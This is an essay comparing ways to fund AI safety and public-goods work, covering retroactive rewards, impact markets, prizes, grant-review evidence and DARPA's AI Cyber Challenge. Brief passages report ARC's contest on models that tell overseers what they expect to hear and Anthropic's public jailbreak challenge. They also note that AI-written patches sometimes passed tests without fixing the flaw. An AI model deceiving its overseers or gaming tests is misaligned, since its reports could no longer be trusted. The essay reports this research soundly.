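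Voting now took two hours on average. The top fifth of applicants received about 70% of the money, and the median reward fell from 45,000 OP to 13,000 OP. Optimism's *Retro Funding 4* reports that 71% of voters who answered a survey thought the method measured impact more accurately than reviewing projects one by one.

Ten of the 16 measures counted only "trusted users", accounts that seemed to belong to real people, so that people couldn't easily inflate the numbers. Some voters thought the test excluded too many real users, while others thought it still let in bots. Applications that created a new account for each customer did badly, because those accounts had no history. Voters could also give extra money to projects whose code was open for anyone to reuse. An outside audit found problems such as missing code or conflicting licences in 20 of the 94 projects that qualified.

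The fifth round returned to voting on projects, because it covered technical work that is harder to count. Each voter got one category of 20 to 30 projects. Optimism also compared experts, identified mainly from their programming records, with other voters. Cervone's *Opening up the ballot box (RF5 edition)* found that non-experts agreed less about which projects were best and spread their money more evenly. If only experts had voted, go-ethereum, a program that much of the Ethereum network runs on, would have received 146,000 OP more than the 235,000 it got. About 80% of voters surveyed after seeing both sets of results preferred the experts' choices.

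Even experts seemed to struggle to judge research. Cervone had expected a few projects to stand out in the category for research and development on Optimism's core software, but its rewards were the most even of the three categories, and experts and non-experts differed least on it.

Across the whole round, 80% of voters gave something to every project in their category, which made it profitable to split a project up. In a discussion of Open Source Observer's *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding*, the organization's co-founder, Cervone, roughly estimated that a small project would get 1–2% of the money and a large one 3–5%, or 5–10% if it applied as five small ones. Upnode received 62,000 OP in the third round and 285,000 OP for three applications in the fifth.

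In a sixth round, Optimism gave 2.4 million OP for work on its own governance. Open Source Observer received 88,000 OP for its reports and data analysis and 36,000 OP for the data systems behind them, although the systems had taken much more effort. Cervone concluded in *Opening up the ballot box (RF6 edition)* that voters were rewarding what they could see. Winners rarely complain that they were paid for the wrong thing, which makes the complaint more believable. But Open Source Observer also builds the metrics that it wants used instead of such votes, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

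### Scoring by algorithm

In 2025 Optimism let voters choose between complete scoring formulas. It set aside 8 million OP for applications and another 8 million for the tools developers use to build them, and paid rewards monthly for six months.

For applications, voters mainly had to choose how to treat change over time. Suppose an application had 1,000 users in January and 5,000 in February. One formula emphasised current use (5,000) and another emphasised growth (4,000). Voters chose a third, which emphasised the lower of the two months (1,000). That formula makes it harder to win a large reward with a brief burst of activity.

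Tools were harder to score because their users are other programmers. Cervone explains in *Unpacking the evaluation algorithms behind Optimism's latest funding round* that the software linked applications, developers and tools in a network, then passed credit along the links. In a simplified version, an application worth 10 points that relies equally on two free libraries would give each 5. Voters chose a formula that gave more weight to tools that many economically important applications depended on. A library could therefore earn a large reward even if no voter had heard of it.

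But many voters chose the formula that was best for their favourite projects, which brought back the old problem in a more complicated form. Others found the technical choices too abstract. Optimism's *Evolution of Retro Funding in Season 8* announced that citizens would no longer vote on the formulas and that Open Source Observer would maintain them, overseen by the Optimism Foundation. Citizens would still vote on budgets and on what kinds of work to reward.

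In four years, Optimism went from asking 22 people which projects they valued to letting one specialist organisation write the scoring rules. It had good reasons for each step, but the result depends heavily on how well that organisation chooses what to count. The formulas also work only for projects that produce data. When Optimism announced the change, several developers asked whether it would still reward education, or governance software with few users.

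### Did the rewards change what people built?

Retroactive rewards go to projects that have already succeeded. If those projects keep growing, the cause may be the reward or whatever made them successful enough to win it. Cervone's *What's been the impact of Retro Funding so far?* found that the number of people working on funded projects rose after the third round, even compared with crypto projects that had never received a reward. This is encouraging, but the comparison projects had not been selected for past success in the same way.

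The 2025 results have the same problem. From January to June, deposits in participating applications rose by $800 million, or 21%. But Uniswap and Morpho, two large financial applications, brought in more than $1 billion between them, while deposits in the rest fell by $235 million. Some of the growth probably came from money moving between applications on Optimism's networks.

In interviews, developers on growing teams said the rewards helped them hire people and pay their bills, and some took Optimism's measures into account when they planned their work. Mature projects generally didn't change their plans. Yet by July, nearly half the money for applications had gone to 64 projects that had been active for over a year and ran on several networks. Rewarding them may have been fair, but the money probably bought less new work than it would have from smaller teams.

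Optimism could have tested this by rewarding a random half of its borderline applicants and following both halves, but it doesn't appear to have done so. Open Source Observer wrote after the fifth round that there was still no data showing that retroactive funding produced better results than other methods.

By mid-2025, the difficulty of proving that Optimism's retroactive rewards worked had become a problem for the budget. A board that advised on spending first proposed 87 million OP for the next year, and it scored the programme's effectiveness at 0 on a scale from −2 to +2 because "causality remains hard to prove". GFX Labs, a prominent participant in Optimism's governance, replied that the board should have to show that the rewards were better than destroying the tokens. According to Optimism's *Budget Board Proposal for Retro Funding for Season 8*, the board cut its proposal to 20 million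 OP for a half-year season and then to 5 million.

### When the buyer stops buying

In January 2026, Optimism announced that it would run no retroactive funding for at least 12 months. Optimism's *Season 9* (2026) explained that the organization wanted to concentrate on its core software and business customers, and had found coordinating many separate teams inefficient. Optimism's *Guide to Season 9* (2026) added that the Optimism Foundation would propose other uses for some or all of the roughly 775 million OP still reserved for rewards.

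Optimism originally set aside 859 million OP, a fifth of all its tokens, for retroactive rewards. By August 2026 it had committed 81.4 million, or 9.5% of that, and it expected to pay no rewards in the year to April 2027, according to Optimism's *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook* (2026). Optimism has also decided to pause the Citizens' House, whose members voted in the reward rounds.

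The token had also lost most of its value. OP was worth about $3 in the third round, but in July 2025 GFX Labs valued 87 million OP at $47 million, or about 54 cents each. At those prices, the third round's median reward, 45,000 OP, would have dropped from about $135,000 to about $24,000.

The buyer may leave before an investor is rewarded, and even if the buyer stays, the reward may be worth much less. A team that saw the third round's results in early 2024 and began a three-year project would finish in 2027, with no programme in place to reward it. Optimism had a large reserve and a public commitment to retroactive rewards, so a new funder with neither would probably find it even harder to persuade investors to wait.

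Optimism never really tested long waits. The fourth round covered work from October 2023 to May 2024, and even the earliest work was less than ten months old when voting ended in July. In 2025 Optimism moved to monthly payments, which developers strongly preferred. This made the rewards easier to rely on, but also more like a salary for software that people already used.

### A small impact market for forecasting

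In 2023 Scott Alexander and Manifund tried a formal market in which investors could buy a share of a project's future reward, something Optimism lacked. They offered $20,000 in rewards for projects that would improve forecasting. Founders sold shares to investors and worked for about six months, and then judges decided what each project had been worth. Alexander chose forecasting partly because he felt able to judge it, possibly with help from Manifold, the prediction-market company that Manifund grew out of.

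The trial had a known buyer, a short wait and a subject its judges understood, but its small size was a weakness. If ten investors had each spent 20 hours comparing projects, at $50 an hour, they would have used $10,000 worth of time to compete for a share of $20,000. A larger market would spread that work over much larger rewards.

Manifund was set up to create impact markets, but it had little to do while it waited for the forecasting projects to finish. A former member of the FTX Future Fund, a large foundation that had just collapsed, suggested that it try regranting, which became one of its main activities. In 2026 Manifund concluded that small trials of impact markets weren't worth the trouble, because few people can judge projects the way a good start-up investor would, and coordinating everyone takes a lot of work. When it proposed a session on impact markets at a conference that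 year, nobody signed up, even though Paul Christiano, who first proposed certificates of impact, was among the speakers.

Manifund still thinks impact markets are the best way anyone knows to coordinate philanthropy on a large scale. It originally planned to prove the idea with small trials and then expand. But if the advantages appear only at a large scale, small trials can't prove or disprove much, and the idea is hard to test without a donor willing to risk millions.

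Its simpler proposal is for more safety projects to start as ordinary companies and sell shares. Suppose a small fund pays $100,000 for a fifth of a company that develops a new safety test. If Coefficient Giving later awards the company a $2 million prize and the company pays all of it out to shareholders, the fund receives $400,000 before tax, which it can spend on other projects. Coefficient could also buy the company's services or invest at a higher price, which would let the first investors sell.

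Shares don't require a new kind of certificate, because company law already settles who owns what and how owners share the proceeds. But the small fund still needs to believe that Coefficient will pay. Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so shares have the same weakness as certificates when a project could do harm. And a company that needs a return may drop research that nobody wants to buy.

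Many of the best-known safety groups, including METR and MATS, are charities, so they have no shares to sell. For them, Manifund plans demonstrations with pretend money, similar to its calculation that the early gift to Timaeus had grown 53-fold. It hopes donors will come to trust its estimates of which funders chose well. That trust could improve ordinary grantmaking even if no real market develops.

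### Prizes for AI safety research

Prize entrants usually carry the financial risk themselves. This works if an entry takes a few weeks of spare time, but few people can afford to work for years on the chance of winning.

One of the first prizes was the AI Alignment Prize, which began in late 2017. Christiano funded it, and Mowshowitz helped run it. In the first round, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant won $5,000 for a short essay on four ways a measure can stop being useful once people aim at it. The essay became the basis of a widely cited paper, so the judges seem to have recognised good work quickly. We don't know whether Garrabrant would have written the essay without the prize. The organisers received fewer entries in later rounds and stopped after the fourth.

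In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano had founded, ran a contest on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows even when a false answer would look just as good to the people checking it. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. The awards totalled $274,000, and the 32 main prizes averaged about $7,800.

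ARC could judge these proposals within weeks because it could check them against its published list of counterexamples, cases in which a training method would produce an AI that told people what they expected to hear. A proposal could win if it got past the known counterexamples, even if ARC then thought of a new one. ARC didn't have to decide whether the proposal would eventually make AI safer. None of the proposals solved the problem, but the contest paid for progress that experts could recognise immediately and that was useful to a small research group.

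The Inverse Scaling Prize, also in 2022, rewarded tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. Such tasks could reveal problems that would grow as companies built bigger models. The organisers offered up to $250,000 but awarded only 11 prizes, all at the lowest level of $5,000. Keeping the rest showed some discipline, since a funder with a prize pool is under pressure to spend it.

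Judges could check the results by running the tasks on models of different sizes, but only on models that existed at the time. Jason Wei and other researchers at Google later tried the 11 winning tasks on a larger model. Performance kept getting worse with model size on only four of them, while on six it got worse and then improved. The prizes had rewarded real findings, but some mattered less than they had first seemed to.

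A prize also depends on the sponsor staying solvent. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its views on AI. Less than two months later its parent company went bankrupt, and the contest ended. Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest the following year and split $225,000 among six essays, but anyone who had written for the original top prize could now win much less.

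More recent prizes have tended to reward results that are easier to check. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, awarded $250,000 to eight safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. One winner, Cybench, measures how well models can hack. Government institutes had used it to test new models before the judges chose it, so the judges had evidence that it was useful, not just well made. But it is less clear what the prize added, since the team had published the benchmark months earlier and it was already in use.

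Also in 2025, Anthropic challenged the public to get a protected version of its Claude model to answer eight forbidden questions. Four people succeeded within a week and shared $55,000. The company knew exactly what it wanted, entrants could see whether they were making progress, and decisions came quickly. A theorist who needs five years to learn whether an idea works can't count on these conditions.

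## Which designs suit speculative safety research?

Long theoretical projects need a funder who will pay salaries before there are many results. Nobody has tracked AI safety grants closely enough to say which kind of funder does this best, but economists have tracked medical research grants for decades. In 2026, a study of machine-learning papers also tested the idea behind funding projects that only one evaluator is enthusiastic about.

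### Patient money

In *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private research charity, chooses people rather than projects. It typically appoints them for five years, renews most of them at least once, and gives those it drops two more years of funding while they look for other support. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder, pays for specific projects for three to five years, and its reviewers often want preliminary results first.

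The economists compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but still needed outside grants, mostly from NIH. They gave more weight to prizewinners whose records resembled those of the HHMI scientists. By their preferred estimate, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39% and nearly doubled the number among the most-cited 1%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than any of their earlier work. If HHMI had only picked better scientists, we would expect more hits but not more flops, so the scientists probably did take bigger risks.

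HHMI scientists also had generous budgets, and they didn't publish more per dollar than NIH grantees. They were already leading researchers when HHMI chose them, so a safety funder that gave a beginner a five-year grant shouldn't expect the same result.

Azoulay and colleagues open with the geneticist Mario Capecchi, who asked NIH in 1980 to fund three projects. All the reviewers disliked the third, a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. NIH approved the grant but advised Capecchi to drop that project. He put almost everything into it, and later shared a Nobel Prize for the result. Letting one enthusiastic reviewer decide wouldn't have saved the project, because no reviewer wanted it. It survived because Capecchi already had money and ignored the advice. This supports having program officers who back a person and then leave them alone, though it is only one case.

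Most scientists in Capecchi's position have reason to be more careful. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examined 103,164 periods of NIH funding and measured risk in four ways, such as how far scientists had moved from their earlier work. NIH renewed the riskiest tenth of grants 9.5% to 24.4% less often than the safest tenth, depending on the measure. The penalty was larger for new investigators, and many independent safety researchers are new. Some penalty may be sensible, since a funder should drop some failed projects. But the study covers only work that NIH had already funded, so the penalty on first applications could be even larger.

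### Can reviewers pick winners?

Program officers and S-process recommenders both need some ability to predict which research will succeed. Two economists tested whether reviewers had this ability, using about 137,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Among grants from the same field and year, held by scientists with similar records, a review score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer papers, so reviewers had noticed something that wasn't on the applicants' CVs.

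*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the top fifth, because NIH now seldom funds anything lower. Among these grants, the score explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. If you picked one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations at all.

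Both results can be true because a small average advantage shows up clearly over 137,000 grants but is nearly useless for choosing between two good applications. Both analyses also left out everything NIH rejected. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* describes a comparison of proposals above NIH's normal funding line with others that NIH funded from below it, and even there the differences weren't enormous. A safety funder should probably put much more effort into finding serious flaws than into deciding whether an application is the 30th or the 40th best.

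### Drawing lots

If nobody can rank the good applications, a funder could choose among them at random. The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) does this in its 1000 Ideas programme, which offers grants of €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years. The FWF's board first removes proposals that are implausible or too safe. An international jury, which doesn't know who the applicants are, then picks the proposals worth funding, and a lottery helps make the final choice.

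Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program*, found that winners later combined fields in more unusual ways than unsuccessful applicants did. Winners' citations also varied more than those of FWF's ordinary grantees. About a fifth of winners said their original approach had failed. FWF had spent €16.3 million on the programme, and winners attributed €47.5 million in later grants to it. In *Funding high-risk research*, Vingre adds that the lottery made applicants' past citations matter less.

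FWF commissioned the evaluation, and later grants show what other funders liked rather than what the research achieved. The programme also combines small grants, anonymity, a stated tolerance for failure and a lottery, so it's hard to know how much the lottery contributed. The British Academy has used a lottery to award small grants since 2022, partly to save its assessors' time.

*Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2018) implies that a partial lottery also reduces the effort applicants waste competing for scarce grants, but lowers the average value of the projects that win. The saving is largest where hundreds of similar applicants compete, so it would probably be smaller in agent foundations, which has few researchers. In a field that small, a juror who understood the work could often guess who wrote an anonymous proposal.

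### Golden tickets

A golden ticket lets one reviewer approve a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process* (2025) describes one version. Three members of a 21-person panel rate each anonymous application, and every reviewer can cast one decisive vote, which the Danish foundation tries to honour. A 2026 White House report recommended that American science agencies use golden tickets, which the National Science Foundation is already piloting, according to COSSA's *White House Issues ‘Golden Age of Science’ Report and 2028 Research Priorities*.

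Nobody has yet shown that the chosen projects turn out better. Few projects will win only because of a ticket, so a funder needs many years to collect enough cases (Feliciani 2026, *Wildcard in the review panel*).

As a substitute, *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) used 10,625 papers that a leading machine-learning conference had rejected. The conference publishes each reviewer's score, and later citations give some idea of what it missed. Wang ranked the rejected papers by several rules and took from the top of each list a tenth as many papers as the conference had accepted that year. The table compares the chosen papers' average citation percentile with that of a random draw.

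| Rule for choosing rejected papers | Difference from a lottery |
|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.6 points |
| Highest single score | +5.6 points |
| Most disagreement among reviewers | +1.9 points |
| One score unusually far above the next highest | −1.1 points |

The last rule, which imitates a golden ticket, did no better than chance. But the S-process works more like the second rule, because a recommender can fund a favourite even if no one else likes it. That rule did almost as well as averaging, but its advantage over chance disappeared once Wang controlled for the average score, so the enthusiast's opinion added nothing measurable to the panel's.

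This counts against relying on a lone enthusiast, but it isn't conclusive. Wang measured average percentiles, and a paper that founds a new field can't rank above the 100th. The usual argument for speculative research depends on a few such papers being worth far more than the rest. The reviewers were also only entering scores, and they might have thought harder if they'd had a single ticket to use. Finally, Wang could trace later citations for only about 70% of the papers.

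### How much carries over to AI safety

The findings about reviewers probably apply best to safety research. Safety grantmakers have had fewer finished projects to learn from than NIH's reviewers, so they are unlikely to be much better at forecasting. The size of HHMI's effect applies least, because it depends on established laboratories and an elite group of scientists.

Citations are also a worse measure of success in safety than in medicine. A paper that helps companies build more capable but less controllable AI might be cited thousands of times, while an essay that changes how twenty alignment researchers work might hardly be cited at all. None of these studies counted harm, so they are a poor guide to any rule that lets one person approve a dangerous project.

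### The case for one enthusiast

Suppose a project is very good, but each of twelve recommenders has only a 20% chance of seeing its merit. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one sees it is about 93% (1 − 0.8¹²), while the chance that a majority (at least seven) does is about 0.4%. A committee that votes would almost never fund this project, while the S-process usually would.

Averaging scores instead of counting votes helps less than one might hope. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) notes that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings, so an average tends to work against them.

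The 93% figure holds only if all twelve recommenders study the application properly. If each recommender in SFF's 2026 round had studied only the required 50 of about 200 applications, with the work spread evenly, three people would have studied each one. The chance that at least one of the three would see the project's merit is 49%. Giving recommenders more time or fewer applications could therefore help unusual projects as much as changing the voting rule.

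### The unilateralist's curse

The same arithmetic also makes harmful projects more likely to be funded. Suppose, for example, that a project would publish a method that makes AI more dangerous, and each recommender has only a 5% chance of wrongly backing it. The chance that at least one of twelve backs it is 46%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who is badly mistaken.

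A funder can reduce the danger by asking for more than one supporter.

| Supporters needed out of twelve | Funds the good project | Funds the harmful project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 46% |
| 2 | 73% | 12% |
| 3 | 44% | 2% |
| 7 | 0.4% | almost never |

Requiring a second supporter removes about three-quarters of the harmful grants and about a fifth of the good ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common and how bad the harmful projects are. If there are twenty good applicants for every harmful one, the requirement is worthwhile only if a harmful project does at least 12 times as much damage as a good one does good. That seems unlikely for a grant that pays a mathematician's salary, but it may not be for an experiment that trains a model to deceive people or copy itself.

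A sensible funder could therefore let one person approve most speculative research but require a second supporter for work that could be dangerous. Neither SFF nor Lightcone Commons has such a rule. Coefficient Giving comes closer by requiring someone besides the investigator to approve a typical grant, but a colleague who hears only the investigator's case may not give an independent opinion.

### When recommenders think alike

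Twelve people who share teachers, friends and reading lists don't judge projects independently. Suppose they fall into four groups of three, and the members of each group always agree. The chance that somebody backs the good project falls from 93% to 59%, and the chance for the harmful one falls from 46% to 19%. Requiring a second supporter then gives no protection, because anyone who backs a project is joined by the other two members of their group. If the funder requires supporters from two different groups, the harmful project gets through only about 1% of the time, but the good one's chance drops to 18%.

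If all twelve evaluators think exactly alike, the good project has a 20% chance of being funded and the harmful one a 5% chance, whatever the voting rule, so the donor gains nothing by hiring more than one of them.

Reviewers who discuss a proposal tend to move their scores towards their colleagues', and they move further when lowering a score than when raising one, according to FAS, an American science policy group. A lone enthusiast may therefore withdraw their support after a meeting. That is sometimes right, since the others may have found a real flaw, but it removes the independence that produced the 93%. Recommenders who rely on the same AI summary of an application may also all miss the same point.

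Feliciani distinguishes between golden tickets that reviewers use before learning their colleagues' opinions and those they use afterwards. Early tickets protect independent judgment, but reviewers may waste them on projects the panel would have funded anyway. SFF's speculation grants work like early tickets, but they waste little when the panel also likes the project, because each grant counts towards the amount the panel recommends.

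### One applicant, four designs

Iris is a hypothetical applicant who works on agent foundations. She has no employer but has written two well-regarded essays. She wants $240,000 for two years' salary to work out when an AI system would keep its goals as it rewrites itself. Perhaps thirty people could follow the work closely, and most of them doubt that her approach will succeed.

A program officer at Coefficient Giving would probably turn Iris down or never take up her case. The foundation's 2025 call set a higher bar for new research agendas, and her grant would be small for the staff time it took. But if an officer came to believe in her, this design could offer her the most. The officer could get approval within weeks, leave her free to change direction, and renew the grant after two years, much as HHMI would.

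Manifund's regrantors might be quicker to say yes, but they gave an average of about $154,000 each in all of 2025, so Iris would probably get a few months' salary or need several backers.

The S-process is her best chance of getting the whole sum. She would need to convince one speculator and then one recommender, and SFF has recommended similar sums for individual alignment theorists before. The risk would come two years later, when a new panel might contain nobody who understood the work. On Lightcone Commons, the people best able to judge her include Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who have worked on these questions for years. If they considered her approach hopeless, few other evaluators would have the background to disagree.

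Quadratic funding would give her very little. If thirty colleagues gave $20 each and the sponsor paid the full match, she would receive $18,000, less than two months' pay. She would need 110 such donors to reach $240,000, more people than can judge the work. She could find them by writing popular posts about AI risk, but then the money would reward her posts rather than her research. A formula that discounts donors with similar giving habits would cut her match further, since her supporters probably give to the same few projects.

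Under retroactive funding, Iris would get nothing until she finished and somebody agreed that the result mattered. On the assumptions that produced a $6.4 million reward for $100,000 of research, an investor would want the promise of about $15 million before paying her salary. No safety funder has offered anything like that for a theorem, so she would probably live on savings or take another job.

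### What rewards and crowds could add

Retroactive rewards look much better when somebody else pays the salary. HHMI's system is partly retroactive, because it renews scientists based on their five best papers from the previous five years. It is also lenient at first. About 15% of the scientists lost their appointment at the first review and 28% of the rest at the second, and the decision clearly depended on their achievements only at the second review. A safety funder could copy this by paying Iris for two years with few conditions and promising a larger award if the work proved useful.

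Rewards also suit the parts of speculative research that other people can check. If Iris's problem can be stated as a precise conjecture, a funder could offer $100,000 for a proof, which experts or proof-checking software could verify. The offer would attract mathematicians no recommender has heard of, and the funder would pay nothing if nobody succeeded. The funder would still have to make the speculative judgment that the conjecture matters for safety.

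Crowds do better when they consist of experts. In distributed peer review, applicants in a funding round also judge some of the other proposals. The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, has been trying it, according to *Distributed Peer Review* by Stafford, one of the trial's evaluators. Reviewers decide alone, so a dominant personality can't sway them as in a panel meeting, according to Social Science Space's *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding* (2025).

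Other theorists could judge Iris's mathematics better than most recommenders, and they might notice a mistake an enthusiast missed. Wang's results also favour pooling opinions if the funder wants good work on average. But the judges would be competing with her for money, and people who have spent years on one approach may be slow to vote for another that would make theirs obsolete. In Iris's case, a crowd of experts would be more useful for checking one supporter's claims than for deciding whether to fund her.

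### How much speed is worth

Many safety researchers expect AI to advance so fast that work finished in five years could come too late. Suppose there is a 15% chance each year that events make Iris's research useless. If the work takes four years, it keeps 52% of its value on average. If the funder takes an extra six months to decide, that falls to 48%. The slower process is then worth the wait only if it leads to projects more than 8% better.

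That is a modest hurdle for a process that catches serious mistakes, but a high one for a process that mostly re-ranks good applications, since NIH's scores did little to distinguish between them. The loss from delay is also larger than these figures if Iris takes a job at an AI company while she waits. A speculation grant of a few months' salary, followed by a proper review, avoids most of this loss.

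The same 15% has a larger effect on which research to fund. A project that pays off in one year keeps 85% of its value, so a four-year project has to be about 1.6 times as valuable to compete with it. HHMI's advantage took four or five years to appear, and by then there would be a roughly even chance that it came too late. A donor who is confident that AI will transform the world very soon should fund less work like Iris's, whichever design they use. But few donors can be that confident, and they will want the theory to exist if progress is slower than they expect.

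There is little direct evidence on whether faster grants lead to better research. IFP's *Science Agencies Need Metascience Units* reports that a British government pilot cut three months from grant decisions, but this shows only that agencies can decide faster. The NSF now plans to test whether funding speed affects the quality and ambition of the results.

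## Which designs suit defensive tools that can be deployed?

A funder of security software can ask the people who use it how well it is working, whereas almost nobody could tell a funder whether Iris's theory was going well. The funder can also count the users and may learn within months whether the software works. This makes it easier to pay for results, and it also means a crowd of users may know something useful to the funder.

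The drawback is that a tool keeps costing money after it succeeds. Unlike a theorem, a security tool must be updated to handle new attacks, operating systems and AI models. If a tool costs $1 million to build and $300,000 a year to maintain, maintenance makes up three-quarters of its total cost over the first ten years of use. Funders who mainly like to start new projects leave others to pay for that maintenance.

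### Many users or few buyers

Developers of a tool with many users can ask those users for money. TechRadar's *Forget big donors* reports that the Tor Project, which makes free software for browsing the internet anonymously, raised over $200,000 from small donors. A service that screens DNA orders can't raise money this way, because its users are the few companies that make synthetic DNA.

Suppose 4,000 people give $5 each to a password manager, and 20 DNA companies give $1,000 each to a screening service. Each raises $20,000. If they share a $1 million matching pool under quadratic funding, the password manager gets about $995,000 and the screening service about $4,700. The screening service might protect far more people, but most of them have never heard of it.

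The companies also have a weak reason to pay. Screening takes up their time and annoys some customers, while most of the benefit goes to people who never buy DNA. A funder who can talk to all 20 companies will learn much more than a crowd could, which favours program officers and S-process recommenders. SecureDNA received $1.5 million through the S-process in 2025.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws, without human help, in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Forty-two teams competed for places in the final, and seven qualified at the semifinal in August 2024. DARPA (2024) put the total prize money at $29.5 million. Seven small companies got $1 million each to take part, and the seven finalists got $2 million each. Prizes at the final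 in August 2025 came to another $8.5 million, including $4 million for the winner (DARPA, 2025).

DARPA paid in stages, so about 70% of the money reached teams before the final. This spared them much of the financial risk that prize entrants usually carry.

The organisers planted flaws in real programs and ran the seven systems for about six days. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the systems found 54 of the 70 planted flaws and repaired 43, taking 45 minutes on average. They also found 18 real flaws already in the programs and repaired 11. In the semifinal, the systems had found 22 planted flaws and one real one. All 11 repairs to real flaws were in Java programs. CyberScoop reports that the systems repaired none of the six real flaws they found in C, the language in which much of the world's basic software is written.

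Planting flaws was a clever way for DARPA to measure defence, because it knew where the flaws were and could count both the ones a tool repaired and the ones it missed. In normal use, people can count only the repaired ones.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined the finalists' code and the competition's records. Some of them had competed, including members of the winning team, though their conclusions don't especially flatter the contestants. They found that reliability largely decided the result. Team Atlanta won with 393 points to 219 for the runner-up, Trail of Bits, and it built most of its lead after its closest rivals' systems had stopped working. A system that reliably applied only basic techniques would have finished in the top three. A funder of deployable tools should want to reward software that keeps running, though this may disappoint anyone hoping for scientific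 breakthroughs.

Judging whether the repairs were correct was harder. Zhang and colleagues gave two fairly simple AI agents the same flaws to repair, then had people check the repairs that passed every automatic test. They found that 38% of one agent's passing repairs and 46% of the other's were wrong. Some stopped the program from crashing without fixing the underlying flaw, while others changed what the program did. Among the finalists, Team Atlanta got 84% of its repairs right and Fuzzing Brain got 23% right.

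DARPA's scoring penalised inaccurate submissions only lightly. A team that was wrong half the time lost 6% of its score on a challenge. Even so, these penalties moved the team Theori from second place to third, which cost it $1.5 million.

The prize money works out at about $1.6 million for each real flaw found in the final, which would be too much to pay for the flaws alone. But the systems spent only about $152 on computing for each successful task, so the value of the contest depends on whether people keep using them. Finalists had to release their systems as open source, and the organisers offered another $1.4 million to teams that applied them to real software. DARPA had teams describe these efforts in a podcast, but nobody appears to have published a count of the projects that now use the systems. The systems were also built around the AI models of 2025, and a one-off prize doesn't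 pay for the work of adapting them to newer models.

### Paying for delivery

A purchase commitment rewards delivery as well as invention. The largest test so far is the commitment for pneumococcal vaccines. Critics, including the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, objected that donors were paying two large companies, Pfizer and GSK, for work they had mostly done, since both had already developed their vaccines for rich countries. The third maker, the Serum Institute of India, qualified for the scheme only about ten years after it began.

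The designers reply that donors also wanted companies to build enough factories to supply poor countries. They point out that the vaccine spread faster in those countries than the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. That is some evidence in their favour, but the two vaccines differed in other ways, and we can't observe what the companies would have done without the subsidy. The scheme is stronger evidence that donors can speed up the spread of a nearly finished product than that they can get a new one invented.

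Getting a deployable tool widely used is often harder than building it. A donor could promise $1 for each DNA order that a company screens, up to $2 million a year. The donor could count only orders above last year's number, to avoid paying companies for screening they already do. The donor would also have to check the quality of the screening, since otherwise a service that approved every order would earn as much as one that caught the dangerous ones.

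### Deep Funding

Prizes and purchase commitments do little for the free libraries that other software relies on. A security tool may use hundreds of them, and its users may not know they exist. Deep Funding tries to pass money down to these libraries. It maps which projects depend on which, then assigns credit along the links.

The method has to estimate how much each main project matters, how much of its money the project should keep, and how to divide the rest among the libraries it uses. Through any one project, a library receives

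*B* × *w* × (1 − *o*) × *u*

where *B* is the total budget, *w* is the project's share of it, *o* is the fraction the project keeps, and *u* is the library's share of what the project passes on. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, an update from the organisers, gives the example of a project with 10% of a $350,000 budget. It gets $35,000, keeps 80% and passes on $7,000. A library with a 30% share of that would get $2,100.

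No panel could study thousands of libraries, so people build AI models that propose all the shares, and human jurors check a sample. Jurors compare two projects at a time and judge how many times as valuable one is as the other. Software then looks for the shares that best fit all their answers. Suppose jurors judge A to be twice as valuable as B, B three times as valuable as C, and A ten times as valuable as C. These answers can't all be right, since the first two imply that A is worth six times as much as C. If the software raises the first two ratios and lowers the third by the same factor until they agree, A gets 65%, B 27% and C 8%.

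At first, the model that came closest to the jury's answers set the funding shares for all projects, including those no juror had looked at. According to Gitcoin, the pilot was to pay $170,000 to software projects and $80,000 to model builders, so nearly a third of the money would be spent on working out how to divide the rest. The post *Deep Funding* describes a later move to a prediction market. Traders bet on the shares a jury would choose and profit if they move the price closer to the jury's answer. A project can buy up its own share to look more important, but it loses money if the jury disagrees.

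The trial in late 2025 compared 45 projects and drew 30 models and more than $10,000 in bets. Of ten model builders who got a subsidy to trade, five made a profit and three made a small loss. The organisers then set out to divide $350,000 among 98 projects and the libraries those projects depend on. At the time of the organisers' update, traders had bet only about $1,500 on this round.

With so little trading, manipulation could easily be profitable. Suppose a project due $3,500 places a $500 bet that doubles its share. If nobody trades against it, the project gains $3,500 in funding and can lose at most $500. Gitcoin sensibly allows an evaluator's judgment to override the market if there are signs of manipulation, but this means the market determines funding only when the organisers trust it.

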